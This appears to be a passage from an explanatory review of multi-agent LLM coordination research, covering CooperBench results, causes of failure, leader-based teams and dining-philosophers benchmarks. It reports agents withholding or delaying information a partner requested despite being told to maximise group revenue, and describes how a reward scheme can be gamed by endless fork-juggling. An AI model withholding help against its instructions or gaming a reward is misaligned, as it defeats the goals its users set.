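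| Model | One agent alone | Two agents | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The percentages in the table come from the counts in the paper's appendix, which imply an overall loss of 46%. The paper's own figures are 30% in the abstract, about 50% for the leading models in the main text, and 41% in an analysis that adjusts for difficulty.

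Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but GPT-5 pairs succeeded in about 28% of tasks with or without messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits, because agents told each other which lines they would change. The agents paid less attention to what the code should do. In one case, two agents exchanged ten messages about a function. One agent explained that a new setting should be off by default, the other later reported it as on, and neither noticed the contradiction.

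Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if that work weren't happening. Another 32% involved broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions. Anne relies on her phone call because she assumes that Bob will use what she tells him, but the largest group of failures shows that a partner may not. For example, one coding agent warned its partner not to add the same section of code, and the partner added it anyway, with an error that made the tests fail. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that Zhu had expected closer coordination from models that could "speak English".

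Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because two agents have to produce changes that can be merged and a single agent doesn't. The gap has also shrunk, from 20 percentage points with GPT-5 to 5 with GPT-5.5. The benchmark's site, CooperBench (2026), reports success rates of 56% for one agent and 51% for two in a May 2026 rerun with the newer model. The GPT-5.5 pairs could fetch each other's code and used a different agent program, so the better model may not explain the whole change. OpenAI has since released newer models, for which the gap may be different.

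In the rerun, some pairs also duplicated one job and neglected the other. In 32% of the pairs, both agents submitted identical code. Each had adapted to its partner by copying its changes, but neither had made sure that both jobs were done, so they ended up with the same feature and lost the other.

Appointing one agent as leader to combine the two features eliminated these identical submissions. The team with a leader, which also had a shared task list and notes, succeeded in 61% of tasks. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, removing the notes reduced its successes from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46. When CooperBench (2026) repeated the comparison with another agent program, the team outperformed a single agent by only 2 percentage points, which is within the noise. Appointing a leader is explicit coordination, because it settles in advance who will do the final step.

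### Withholding help and doing nothing

An agent that doesn't inform its partner may not have noticed what the partner needs, or it may have noticed and not helped. *EnactToM* can't fully separate these explanations. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents need information that others hold, and those others lose nothing by sending it. The researchers told the agents to maximise the group's total revenue, but some still withheld or delayed information that a partner had requested. A request makes the partner's need explicit, so a lack of perspective-taking is a less likely explanation.

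Contributing too little may be a more common problem than keeping facts private. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 456 records of failed communication. In 186 of them, an agent contributed little or nothing, while 29 involved poor sharing of information. The larger category includes agents that repeated others or gave blank answers, so the count doesn't show how often agents left an action to a partner.

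Other researchers test for deadlock with the *dining philosophers*, a standard problem in computer science. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at the same time and hold on to it, nobody can eat. They can avoid this by numbering the forks and always picking up the lower-numbered one first. Because the reasoning is easy, *DPBench* (2026) uses the problem to study which rules of interaction make coordination possible. Unlike two lazy people at a door, either of whom could open it, each philosopher is waiting for a fork that somebody else is holding.

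A test that penalises only deadlock can miss the other kind of failure, infinite execution. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), a group earns 1 point for avoiding deadlock and a bonus for meals, and loses points for idling and for sharing meals unequally. A group that never eats can still score 1.0 if it avoids deadlock and the idling penalty. Philosophers could do this in an infinite execution by repeatedly picking up forks and putting them down again.
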